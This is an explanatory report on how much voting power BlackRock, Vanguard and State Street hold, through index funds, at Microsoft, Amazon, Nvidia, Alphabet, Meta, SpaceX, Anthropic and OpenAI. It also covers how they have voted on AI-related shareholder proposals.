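# Index funds as a shareholder check on AI companies

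## What do BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own in the AI companies, and who votes the shares?

The American firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the Big Three) are the world's three largest managers of index funds. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, in fixed proportions. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are near the top of almost every such list, so the Big Three have become the largest outside shareholders of the companies that build, finance and equip much of advanced AI. Since 2026, newly listed developers such as SpaceX, which owns xAI, have been joining the same lists.

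Most shares carry votes, and shareholders elect the board that hires and fires the chief executive. People who worry that companies are developing AI carelessly or too fast have therefore looked to the Big Three as a possible check, alongside regulators and the courts. Their power as a check depends first on how many shares they hold, who casts the votes, and what a vote can make a company do.

### How an index fund holds and votes its shares

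An index fund holds the companies on a list, called an index, in proportion to their value, whereas the manager of an "active" fund chooses which companies to buy. If one company accounts for 5% of the index's value, the fund keeps 5% of its money in that company. The fund buys a little of everything when savers add money and sells a little of everything when they withdraw it. Savers pay a very low fee for a return that matches the index. If the manager sold Meta out of dislike for its safety practices, the fund's return would drift away from the index and savers would not get what they paid for.

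Most investors show displeasure with a company by selling its shares, but an index fund has to hold the companies in its index. Its manager can open another fund that tracks an index without the company, and some savers may move to it, but the original fund will still hold the shares. The manager's remaining options are to vote those shares and talk to the company, which the industry calls stewardship.

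Savers don't normally vote the shares because they don't own them. They own a piece of the fund, a legal entity that owns the shares and whose board leaves the voting to the manager. Voting would also be impractical for savers, since a broad fund may hold hundreds or thousands of companies, each with a dozen or more items on its yearly ballot. Vanguard (2026) describes a stewardship team that votes and meets with companies under policies adopted by each fund's board or its adviser, except where investors have chosen a different policy through a voting-choice programme.

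Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) went out around 24 April for a meeting on 5 June, and anyone who held voting shares on 6 April could vote. Large holders vote by proxy, sending their instructions ahead of time instead of attending. The ballot covered ten directors, the auditor, a stock plan, executive pay and a set of shareholder proposals. The board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal.

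### The five companies and the stakes

The five do different things in AI:

- Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, rents out computing power and trains some models of its own.
- Alphabet, Google's parent, trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic.
- Meta trains its own advanced models and has set itself the goal of "personal superintelligence".
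- Amazon has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and trains smaller models itself.
- Nvidia sells the processors on which most other developers train, and invests in several of its customers.

The percentages below are shares of each class held at the end of 2025, except where the text after the table gives another date.

| Company and share class | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street | Together |
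|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (one class) | 9.7% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 21.6% |
| Alphabet Class A (one vote each) | 9.1% | 7.6% | about 3.8% | about 20.5% |
| Alphabet Class C (no vote) | 7.7% | 6.6% | about 3.8% | about 18% |
| Amazon (one class) | 7.9% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| Meta Class A (one vote each) | 9.1% | 7.8% | 4.1% | 21.1% |
| Nvidia (one class), estimate | 8–9.7% | 7–8% | about 4% | about 20% |

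Totals come from unrounded figures. Alphabet and Meta also have Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to founders and other insiders, so the 7.2% of Meta's Class A shares officially listed for BlackRock carries only 2.8% of the votes.

The figures in Vanguard's column come from its *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* (2026), which gives holdings at 31 December 2025. Vanguard published it as an aid to the market, not as a regulatory filing. The BlackRock and State Street figures come from Form 13F, the quarterly holdings report that large managers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Data sites compile these reports, and the figures here are from PortfolioSavvy for Amazon, Blarkad's *Meta Platforms, Inc* for Meta, and Investing.com's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* for Microsoft. The Investing.com page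 gives no reporting dates, but its count for Vanguard is within 0.01% of Vanguard's own year-end number, so its BlackRock and State Street figures are probably for the same date. The number of Microsoft shares, 7.43 billion, comes from the results that Microsoft (2025) filed after its December 2025 meeting.

Data sites often mix Alphabet's share classes. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot* lists BlackRock's Class A shares, and PortfolioSavvy's *Alphabet Inc* lists BlackRock's Class A and Class C shares combined, so the difference is BlackRock's Class C holding. Alphabet's total share counts come from its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). State Street's 429.9 million shares, from mid-2026 data in Blarkad's *Alphabet Inc*, are 3.8% of the two classes combined. For early 2026, HoldingsIntel values State Street's Class A holding at $65.1 billion and BlackRock's at $128.5 billion, which also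 puts State Street at about 3.8% of Class A.

The Nvidia row is inferred from how index funds work and should be accurate to within a percentage point or two. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds nearly the same fraction of the freely traded shares of every company in the index. Large blocks held by insiders do not count as freely traded, which explains most of Amazon's lower total. Amazon's directors and executives own 8.9% of the company, and Jeff Bezos holds nearly all of that, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026). Without their shares, the Big Three's 18.4% becomes 20.2%. Nvidia has one class of ordinary shares and its founder owns a few percent, so its figures should fall between Amazon's and Microsoft's.

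### Shares reported and shares voted

The companies' own 2026 documents give different figures for these stakes, and almost none for Vanguard. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists BlackRock and the fund manager Fidelity as the only outside holders above 5%. Vanguard, the largest outside holder, appears in a footnote as owning no Class A shares. On 12 January 2026 Vanguard divided its fund management between two subsidiaries, Vanguard Capital Management and Vanguard Portfolio Management. The shares stayed in the same funds, but the subsidiaries now report separately, and neither had yet filed a report on its Meta stake when the statement went out.

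Data sites can give the same misleading impression. Simply Wall St lists Vanguard Capital Management with 7.12% of Microsoft, which makes it look as though Vanguard had sold a quarter of its holding. Gunpowder's (2026) summary of filings puts that subsidiary at 7.48% on 31 March 2026. The other subsidiary's 2.2% has to be added to either figure, but it will not appear in the companies' ownership tables because it is below the 5% reporting threshold. State Street, at about 4%, is left out for the same reason.

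The age of the figures also matters. BlackRock's official stakes of 6.1% of Alphabet's Class A shares and 7.2% of Meta's come from Schedule 13G forms it filed on 12 February 2024. Schedule 13G is the short disclosure for holders above 5% who do not seek to influence control of a company.

The 13G is still the best public source on voting, because managers must report in it how many shares they may vote and how many they may sell. For Meta, BlackRock reported the power to sell 157.8 million shares and to vote 143.0 million. For Alphabet, the figures were 356.9 million and 321.1 million. In both cases it could vote about nine shares in ten. Most of the other tenth belongs to clients such as pension funds, which hire BlackRock to invest but keep the vote. Funds also give up some votes when they lend shares for a fee, because the vote goes with the share until the fund calls it back.

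In February 2024 Vanguard reported 493.8 million Class A shares of Alphabet but shared voting power over only 7.9 million of them, or 1.6%. The proportion at Meta was also 1.6%. This is probably because the vote legally belongs to each Vanguard fund, so Vanguard did not count it as its own, even though its staff voted on the funds' behalf. Vanguard's 2026 paper supports this explanation, since it names the two stewardship teams that will "administer proxy voting activities" for the funds. The percentages in the table should therefore be reduced by about a tenth for BlackRock, but probably only slightly for Vanguard.

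### The same three managers across the market

This ownership pattern is not unique to AI companies. *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo, 2017) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, counted as one holder, would be the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 firms. That result depends on combining their stakes, although the three compete for the same savers and vote separately. At Amazon, Bezos holds more than any one of them but less than the three combined. At Meta, the three together own about 18% of all shares and Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.5%, though his shares carry most of the votes.

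Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *The Specter of the Giant Three*, found that the three firms' combined stake in S&P 500 companies had almost quadrupled in two decades, to about a fifth. Because many small shareholders never vote, that stake amounted to about a quarter of the votes cast. Assuming past growth continued, they estimated that the three could cast as much as 40% of the votes by the late 2030s.

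The projection requires the three managers' combined share of the vote to grow by about three quarters of a percentage point a year. SecForm4's list, *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation*, shows Vanguard holding 8.62% of Microsoft at the end of 2022, 8.95% a year later and 9.7% by the end of 2025. That is a gain of about a third of a point a year, roughly half the growth required from all three managers. One manager at one company is thin evidence, but it does not make the projection look unrealistic. The three managers' combined stakes in the AI companies are now between 18% and 22%, close to the average that Bebchuk and Hirst measured in the late 2010s. Growth may have slowed, or the managers' stakes in the very largest companies may just be below average.

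### What a shareholder can make a company do

Electing directors is shareholders' strongest ordinary power. At Alphabet every director stands for election each year and needs a majority, and Microsoft (2025) also requires a majority of the votes cast. Under the usual company policy, a director who loses an uncontested election must offer to resign, and the remaining directors decide whether to accept. Removing a board against its will requires a rival slate of candidates, and a manager that files on Schedule 13G would have to give up that form before running one. A large vote against a director does reliably embarrass that director and warn the others.

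Votes on executive pay are advisory, so a board that loses one doesn't have to change anything. Alphabet and Meta hold them every three years. Votes on stock plans attract less attention but are binding. In 2026 Alphabet asked its shareholders for another 200 million Class C shares to award to staff, which it could not have added without their approval. Microsoft's shareholders approved a new plan in December 2025. AI companies pay their researchers largely in stock, so rejecting a stock plan would hurt a company more than a lost pay vote, though shareholders who did so would also be damaging a company they own.

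Shareholders can put proposals on the ballot, but nearly all are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they win a majority. Meta's May 2026 ballot had ten such proposals. One, from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, asked for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI. Meta's board replied that the company already had the necessary safeguards and didn't need the report. A majority vote would have put pressure on the board to write the report but not required it to.

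Much of the contact between fund managers and companies happens through engagement, meaning private meetings or letters in which a shareholder questions directors or executives. Amazon (2026) reports that it had engaged with 66 of its 100 largest outside shareholders since the start of 2025, and that its lead independent director met holders of more than 22% of the stock. Meta reports meetings with over 50 shareholders who together hold about 40% of its shares, with AI among the main topics. Executives don't have to act on what they hear in these meetings, but they have reason to take it seriously because shareholders can vote at the next annual meeting. Of the five companies, Microsoft has the next annual meeting, on 8 December 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* (2026).

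A manager can also publish its voting policy, publicly explain a vote or write an open letter. None of these forces the company to act either, but they can persuade other shareholders.

Besides a binding vote, a lawsuit is the only way shareholders can compel a company to act. They can ask a court for a company's internal records, claim damages for misleading statements, or sue directors on the company's behalf for neglecting their duties. But American courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and with reasonable information. Directors who released a new AI model after weighing its dangers would probably be safe from a suit for neglect, though their position would be weaker if they had never asked about those dangers.

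## At which AI companies could their votes change a result?

The Big Three hold about a fifth of the voting shares open to ordinary investors at each of the five large AI companies. That can settle a close vote at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders outvote everyone else combined. SpaceX and Anthropic, which went public in 2026, give outside shareholders even less say.

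### When a bloc of shares decides a vote

Suppose a group of investors owns a fraction b of a company's shares and votes them all the same way. Turnout, t, is the fraction of the company's shares that are voted. Unvoted shares aren't counted, so the group casts b/t of the votes, more than its share of the company. Everyone else casts the remaining 1 − b/t.

A proposal passes with more than half of the votes. If the group backs it, the other voters only have to make up the difference between b/t and a half. As a fraction of their own votes, they must supply:

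(0.5 − b/t) / (1 − b/t)

If the group opposes the proposal, the proposal needs 0.5 / (1 − b/t) of the other votes to pass.

A group that holds 20% of the shares at a company with 80% turnout casts 25% of the votes. A proposal then needs a third of the other votes to pass if the group supports it, and two thirds if the group opposes it. The group therefore decides the result only when support among the other voters is between a third and two thirds.

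Lower turnout gives the group more influence. If only 70% of shares vote, the group can decide the result with the same 20% holding whenever support among the other votes is between 30% and 70%. At 90% turnout, that range narrows to between 36% and 64%.

The calculation treats the Big Three as one voter, although they vote separately and sometimes disagree. Vanguard alone, with 9.7% of Microsoft, casts about 12% of the votes at 80% turnout. Its vote decides the result only when between 43% and 57% of all the other votes, including BlackRock's and State Street's, are in favour. The figures for the bloc therefore show the most influence the three could have if they all voted the same way.

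### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each have one class of ordinary shares with one vote per share, and none has a majority owner, so the formula applies directly. BlackRock can vote only about nine in ten of the shares it manages, which reduces the Big Three's voting stake to about 20.8% at Microsoft, 17.7% at Amazon and 19% at Nvidia.

The figures below assume 80% turnout at all three companies, the average implied by Bebchuk and Hirst's finding that a fifth of the shares in S&P 500 companies amounted to a quarter of the votes cast. Turnout at any one company may be several points higher or lower. At Microsoft, the deciding range would be 29% to 71% with 70% turnout and 35% to 65% with 90% turnout, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact turnout.

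Founders' holdings affect the result more than turnout does. A founder who sits on the board will nearly always vote with it, and boards nearly always oppose shareholder proposals. If such insiders own a fraction f of the shares, a proposal needs (0.5 − b/t) / (1 − b/t − f/t) of the votes cast by everyone other than the insiders and the Big Three if the Big Three support it, and 0.5 / (1 − b/t − f/t) if they oppose it. Amazon's directors and executives, chiefly Jeff Bezos, own 8.9%. For Nvidia, the table uses a round figure of 4% for the founder, Jensen Huang. No director or executive of Microsoft owns a comparable block.

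| Company | Votes cast by the Big Three | Votes cast by insiders | Support needed from other voters if the Big Three are in favour | Support needed if they are against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 26% | close to 0 | 32% | 68% |
| Amazon | 22% | 11% | 42% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 24% | 5% | 37% | 70% |

At Amazon, a proposal that Bezos and the Big Three all oppose needs three quarters of the other shareholders' votes to pass, so the Big Three are better placed to block proposals there than to pass them. They are also less able to rescue an unpopular one than their stake suggests.

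So far, AI proposals have had too little support for the Big Three's votes to pass them. The best-supported one at Amazon in 2026, which asked how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets, got 18.4% of the vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The Big Three's votes could have made the most difference if all three managers voted against it. Even in that case, switching their votes would have raised support by 22 points to just over 40%, and the proposal would still have failed.

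The same arithmetic applies to directors who stand unopposed at a company with a majority rule. If the Big Three voted against a Microsoft director, 32% of the other voters would have to join them to defeat that director. Most directors of large companies face opposition of only a few percent. If 5% of the other voters were opposed, adding the Big Three would bring the vote against the director to about 30%. The director would keep the seat, but that would be a strong protest at a company where directors expect to win easily. To remove a director, the Big Three would need a cause that had already persuaded a large minority of other investors.

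### Alphabet and Meta

The formula isn't useful when one side holds more than half of the votes. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, put the founders' share of the votes at the 2026 annual meetings at 52.9% for Alphabet and 60.8% for Meta. If every other shareholder had voted for a proposal that the founders opposed, it would have received 47.1% at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta.

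Founders get voting control through dual-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than those sold to the public. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares, nearly all of them Class B, with ten votes each. For every 100 shares in the company, his 13.5 carry 135 votes and the other 86.5 carry about one vote each. That gives him 135 of 221.5 votes, or 61%, close to the Glass Lewis figure. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold ten-vote shares, and Alphabet can pay its staff in non-voting Class C shares without diluting the founders' votes.

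The Big Three hold a fifth of the Class A shares at Meta and Alphabet, but this gives them only about 8% of all votes at Meta and somewhat under 10% at Alphabet, too few to change a result.

Many outside shareholders dislike this arrangement. In 2026 both companies voted on proposals to give every share one vote. The official results were 31.2% in favour at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, which look like clear defeats. To find the support among outside shareholders, divide each result by the share of votes that the founders did not hold:

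- Alphabet: 31.2% / (1 − 0.529) = 66%
- Meta: 26.5% / (1 − 0.608) = 68%

The calculation assumes that the founders voted against the proposals and that every share voted. The first assumption is close to certain, because the founders' votes alone would have passed either proposal. But outside shareholders don't all vote, so the founders cast a larger share of the votes than the calculation assumes, and support among the outsiders who voted was higher than it shows. If only 80% of the outside votes were cast, that support was about 75% at Alphabet and 78% at Meta. Glass Lewis also concluded that a majority of independent shareholders at both companies backed the change. By the same calculation, the AI proposal most popular with outside shareholders, on the sources of training data, got about 26% of the outside vote at each company.

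At a controlled company, the Big Three can still affect whether a proposal wins a majority of the outside vote, which excludes the controlling shareholder's shares. They hold about a fifth of Meta's Class A shares, so a proposal with 45% support among the other outside holders would win an outside majority with their support and fall well short without it. Companies don't have to publish the outside vote separately. Another proposal on Meta's 2026 ballot asked the company to report results by share class. Excluding the founder's votes, Glass Lewis counted near-majority support for that proposal and majority support for one to hold the pay vote every year instead of every third year, but Meta's board can ignore both proposals.

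The founders could lose control by selling their Class B shares, which turn into ordinary one-vote shares when sold. Each share sold takes ten votes from the founders and adds one to the other side. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would fall to half of all votes if they sold about a tenth of their Class B shares. Assuming that a fifth of the outside votes went uncast, they would keep winning until they had sold about a quarter. At Meta, Zuckerberg would have to sell about a third to fall to half of all votes, and nearly half to start losing. Alphabet is therefore closer than Meta to becoming a company where the Big Three could decide a vote, but Page and Brin would have to sell shares for that to happen.

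### SpaceX

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), the document that a company must give to buyers of its new shares, describes a voting structure like Meta's, but with a much larger majority for Musk. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Musk holds 91.6% of the Class B shares. He had 82.3% of all votes after the banks running the sale used their option to sell more shares.

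By a rough estimate from the prospectus, the public bought about 1% of the votes. Musk's 849 million Class A shares and 5.2 billion Class B shares carry about 53 billion votes. If that is 82.4% of the total, there are about 64 billion votes in all. SpaceX sold 639 million shares to the public, including the option. All the Class A shares that Musk doesn't own, including those still held by employees and early investors, carry about 10% of the votes.

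Even if the Big Three held a fifth of those Class A shares, they would have only 2% of the votes. Musk's total includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but must still earn by meeting performance targets. One set of targets involves a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants, according to New Space Economy (2026). Without the unearned shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

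SpaceX also gave Musk protections beyond his majority:

- Class B holders elect a majority of the board for as long as any Class B shares exist, so Musk chooses those directors even if his share of the total vote falls.
- Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. A group of fund overseers pointed out in a letter, which Fortune (2026) reported in May, that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself.
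- SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee.
- Shareholders need $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares to put forward a proposal, according to New Space Economy. A Big Three manager could meet that easily, but many of the small holders who fill the ballots at Meta and Amazon could not.
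- SpaceX can issue 10 billion Class C shares with no votes, as the Miami Herald reported, so it can raise money for years without diluting Musk.

Shareholders must also take disputes to private arbitration and can't bring them as a group. Meta's outside shareholders can't win a vote either, but they can still go to court.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, with an option for the banks to sell 147 million more. Its structure differs from those of the founder-controlled companies, because it divides control between the founders and an independent trust and separates both from ownership. There are five classes of share:

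- Class A is the class sold to the public, with one vote per share. However many Class A shares exist, together they carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A company called Founder LLC holds it for Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with up to five trustees. The trust uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors.
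- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but no ordinary votes. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google.
- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits.

General matters include any shareholder proposal and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. So the founders decide every ordinary vote, and the trust fills most of the board seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quoted Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

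The seven founders have one vote each on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, but Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away 98% of them and keep a say over the deciding vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic wealth. At Meta or Alphabet, giving away that much stock would normally end a founder's control.

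The trust can replace most of the directors, but NDTV Profit found nothing in the prospectus that lets it dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. It would have to choose directors willing to dismiss him. In late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. The trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

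Outside shareholders could matter at Anthropic in two situations. The first is a deadlock among the founders. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split in the Class A vote. With seven founders and one vote each, a deadlock would require an abstention, or one founder leaving and the rest splitting evenly. The Class A vote would then decide the outcome, and the Big Three would have the kind of influence the formula describes, though the founders' own Class A shares would count too.

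The other situation is the end of Class F, which happens if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide general matters. The trust would still choose most of the board, and Anthropic would divide its directors into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Class A holders would elect only the remaining directors, and about a third of those seats would come up for election each year.

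Anthropic defends the arrangement as a way to keep investors from pushing it off its mission, which is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh that mission against shareholders' returns. The arrangement prevents shareholders from forcing Anthropic to move faster, but it would also prevent the Big Three from forcing it to be more cautious. How careful the company is depends on its seven founders and a few trustees.

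The Big Three also own large parts of Amazon and Alphabet, which both hold stakes in Anthropic. This doesn't give the Big Three an indirect say in Anthropic's shareholder votes, because the Anthropic shares the two companies hold are mostly Class N, which carry no ordinary votes. Amazon and Google could attach conditions to their contracts to supply Anthropic with computing power, but their managers would make that commercial decision, and a shareholder vote at Anthropic could not affect it.

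### OpenAI

OpenAI had not listed its shares by November 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Its president, Greg Brockman, later said he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI may have started the process without publishing a prospectus, because US companies can submit a draft to the SEC in confidence.

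Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them. Unless OpenAI changes this arrangement before it goes public, buyers of its shares will not choose its board.

For now, index funds' main link to OpenAI is through Microsoft, which owns a large stake in it. This link is more useful than the one to Anthropic through Amazon, because the Big Three can decide a close vote at Microsoft. A shareholder proposal could ask Microsoft to report on the risks of its investment in OpenAI or on the safety conditions in its contracts. Microsoft's board would still decide how to respond to the report.

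### How new listings reach index funds

An index fund buys a newly listed company when the company joins its index. Until 2026, most providers of the main indexes made new companies wait weeks or months. SpaceX was going to be one of the largest companies in the world on its first day of trading, and several providers changed their rules in the weeks before it listed. MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* (2026) describes the changes:

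- Nasdaq, which runs the Nasdaq-100 index as well as the exchange, had required at least three full calendar months of trading. From 1 May 2026 it lets in a new company after its 15th trading day if the company would rank among the 40 largest in the index. It also dropped its rule that at least 10% of a company's shares must be open to public investors.
- FTSE Russell began to admit very large listings after five trading days. Its standard rules require at least 5% of a company's shares and 5% of its votes to be in public hands, but it added exceptions for companies that should meet those tests within a year.
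- S&P Dow Jones Indices relaxed the equivalent rule for its broadest US indexes and left its main index, the S&P 500, alone.

MSCI and Morningstar already had ways to add large new listings quickly. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) gives the times when its funds expected to buy Anthropic, and Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives Anthropic's date for joining the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large US companies. The table combines these with the dates when SpaceX joined the indexes.

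| Index | Rule for the largest new listings | SpaceX, listed 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, listed 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE global indexes | After 5 trading days | 22 June | Late November (expected) |
| Russell 1000 | After 5 trading days | 29 June | 14 December (due) |
| MSCI indexes | After 10 trading days | 29 June | Early December (expected) |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | 7 July | 21 December (due) |
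| S&P 500 | After 12 months, with tests of profit and float | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic is waiting longer than SpaceX did to join two of these indexes only because it listed shortly before their regular December reviews. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) explained that FTSE Russell and Nasdaq could add it during those reviews. The Nasdaq-100 is also one of the less important indexes for the Big Three. The largest fund that tracks it belongs to Invesco, a competitor, while Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street have far more money in funds that track the broad US market or the S&P 500.

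The S&P 500 is the important exception. To join, a company needs 12 months of trading, at least a tenth of its shares open to public investors, and a profit in both its latest quarter and its latest four quarters combined. S&P considered waiving these rules for exceptionally large listings but decided on 4 June 2026 to keep them, reasoning that size alone should not earn an exemption. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so it could miss the November 2027 date by a wide margin.

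Anthropic's small float, the part of its shares that public investors can trade, also keeps the funds' stakes small. Most indexes weight a company by its float rather than its total value, so an index fund buys Anthropic as if it were a fraction of its real size. MoneySense put the planned float at 6.3% of outstanding shares. The company then enlarged the sale and the banks used their option to buy more shares, which brings the float to about 8.6% on the same share count. Before the final price was set, Vanguard estimated that the stock would make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its fund for the whole US market, or $5 to $15 of every $10,000 invested.

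Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) reports that Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, expected index funds of all managers to buy about 28% of the shares on sale. MoneySense estimated that the 825 million shares in the original plan would carry about 5.5% of Anthropic's votes, and the enlarged sale raises that to about 7%. If index funds bought 28% of the enlarged sale, together they would hold about 2% of the general votes, and the Big Three would hold only part of that. Any shares that the Big Three's other funds bought before the listing would be in addition.

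The stake will grow because index funds have to buy more shares as the float expands. Employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and more shares enter the float as those agreements expire. The MoneySense estimate implies that Anthropic has somewhat under 8 billion Class A shares, of which the founders hold about 1.7 billion. If all the other Class A shares eventually traded freely and the Big Three held a fifth of them, the Big Three would have about 16% of the Class A shares and 8% of the general votes. That is similar to their position at Meta today, and it would change a result only if the founders were deadlocked.

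Fast entry may also weaken shareholders before a company's first annual meeting. Investors who dislike weak votes can ordinarily offer less for the shares, so founders who insist on control raise less money. An index fund can't bargain and buys at the market price on the day the company joins the index. Index funds are expected to take more than a quarter of the shares on sale, so a large group of buyers would accept the market price however many votes the shares carry.

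It's hard to say how much this matters. Other investors buy most of the shares and could demand a discount for weaker votes, but they don't seem to mind them much. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, dual-class technology listings have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class listings have trailed slightly. This may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, but it still gives the next AI developer to list little reason to offer stronger votes.

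Index providers have more power here than fund managers because they can require a company to give public shareholders votes before adding it to an index. FTSE Russell's 5% test is a weak requirement of this kind, and Anthropic narrowly passed it under its original plan. The shares SpaceX sold to the public carried about 1% of its votes, so it presumably relied on the new exception to the test.

### Where the Big Three could decide a vote

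The stakes below are as of the end of 2025, except those marked as estimates. The ranges show the levels of support among other voters, excluding insiders, at which the Big Three's votes would decide the result.

| Company | Big Three stake | Who holds the majority of votes | Could the Big Three decide a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21.6% | Nobody | Yes, if 32% to 68% of other voters are in favour |
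| Amazon | 18.4% | Nobody; insiders, mainly Jeff Bezos, own 8.9% | Yes, if 42% to 75% are in favour |
| Nvidia | About 20% (estimate) | Nobody; the founder owns a few percent | Yes, if 37% to 70% are in favour |
| Alphabet | About 20.5% of Class A | The founders, with 52.9% | No |
| Meta | 21.1% of Class A | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% | No |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Probably under 2% of votes (estimate) | Elon Musk, with 82.3% | No |
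| Anthropic | Probably under 2% of general votes (estimate) | The co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects most directors | Only if the founders deadlock, and then only in a close Class A vote |
| OpenAI | None directly; not listed | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | No |

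## How have they voted on AI, and what have they said?

Since 2024 shareholders have voted on AI proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and every proposal has failed. Most were requests for a report on training data, false information, the energy use of data centres, or the treatment of workers and customers. None of the proposals on the four companies' 2026 ballots was about losing control of AI systems, dangerous capabilities or the pace of development. The Big Three rarely support environmental or social proposals, and they have said very little publicly about what they expect from AI companies.

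### What the proposals asked for

Shareholders began filing AI proposals in noticeable numbers in 2024. Glass Lewis found that several of that year's proposals went to media companies such as Netflix and Paramount, probably because of the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023. Since then nearly all have gone to technology companies or firms close to that sector, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have received the most.

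At those three companies, the proposals have asked for the following:

- A yearly report on the risks of using other people's data improperly to train and run AI. The conservative National Legal and Policy Center filed this at Alphabet and Meta. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from a UN-backed network of investors, records that it covered risks to "public welfare" as well as to the company's finances.
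- An outside assessment of what more Google could do to detect and remove false information that its AI produces. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, filed this at Alphabet.
- A report on how the company will keep its climate commitments while it builds data centres for AI. Groups including As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy organisation, filed it at all three companies in 2026.
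- Formal responsibility for AI on the board. A Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the duties of the board's audit committee. An earlier proposal asked Amazon for a committee of independent directors on AI risks.
- An assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertising, and a report on Alphabet's water use.
- A council of warehouse workers and outside experts to review Amazon's use of AI and robots, including in hiring, scheduling and dismissal. United for Respect (2026), a workers' campaign group, published the text.

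The companies' boards opposed all of these proposals, usually saying that the companies already had the policy or published the information. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reported that all three companies gave this reply to the climate proposals. In response to the church pension plan, Alphabet's board cited its technical expertise and a Risk and Compliance Committee it created in October 2025.

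Shareholder proposals at Microsoft have focused on its customers. One asks the company to report on whether its checks can detect customers, such as armed forces, who use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. It received over 26% of the vote in December 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by supporters of the proposal. The supporters cite Microsoft's own finding that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in the company's cloud. Another 2025 proposal, on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, received over 27%.

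The first of these is back on the ballot for 8 December 2026. Its filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists the other three proposals as climate disclosure, data operations in conflict zones, and splitting the roles of chairman and chief executive. The board recommends voting against all four.

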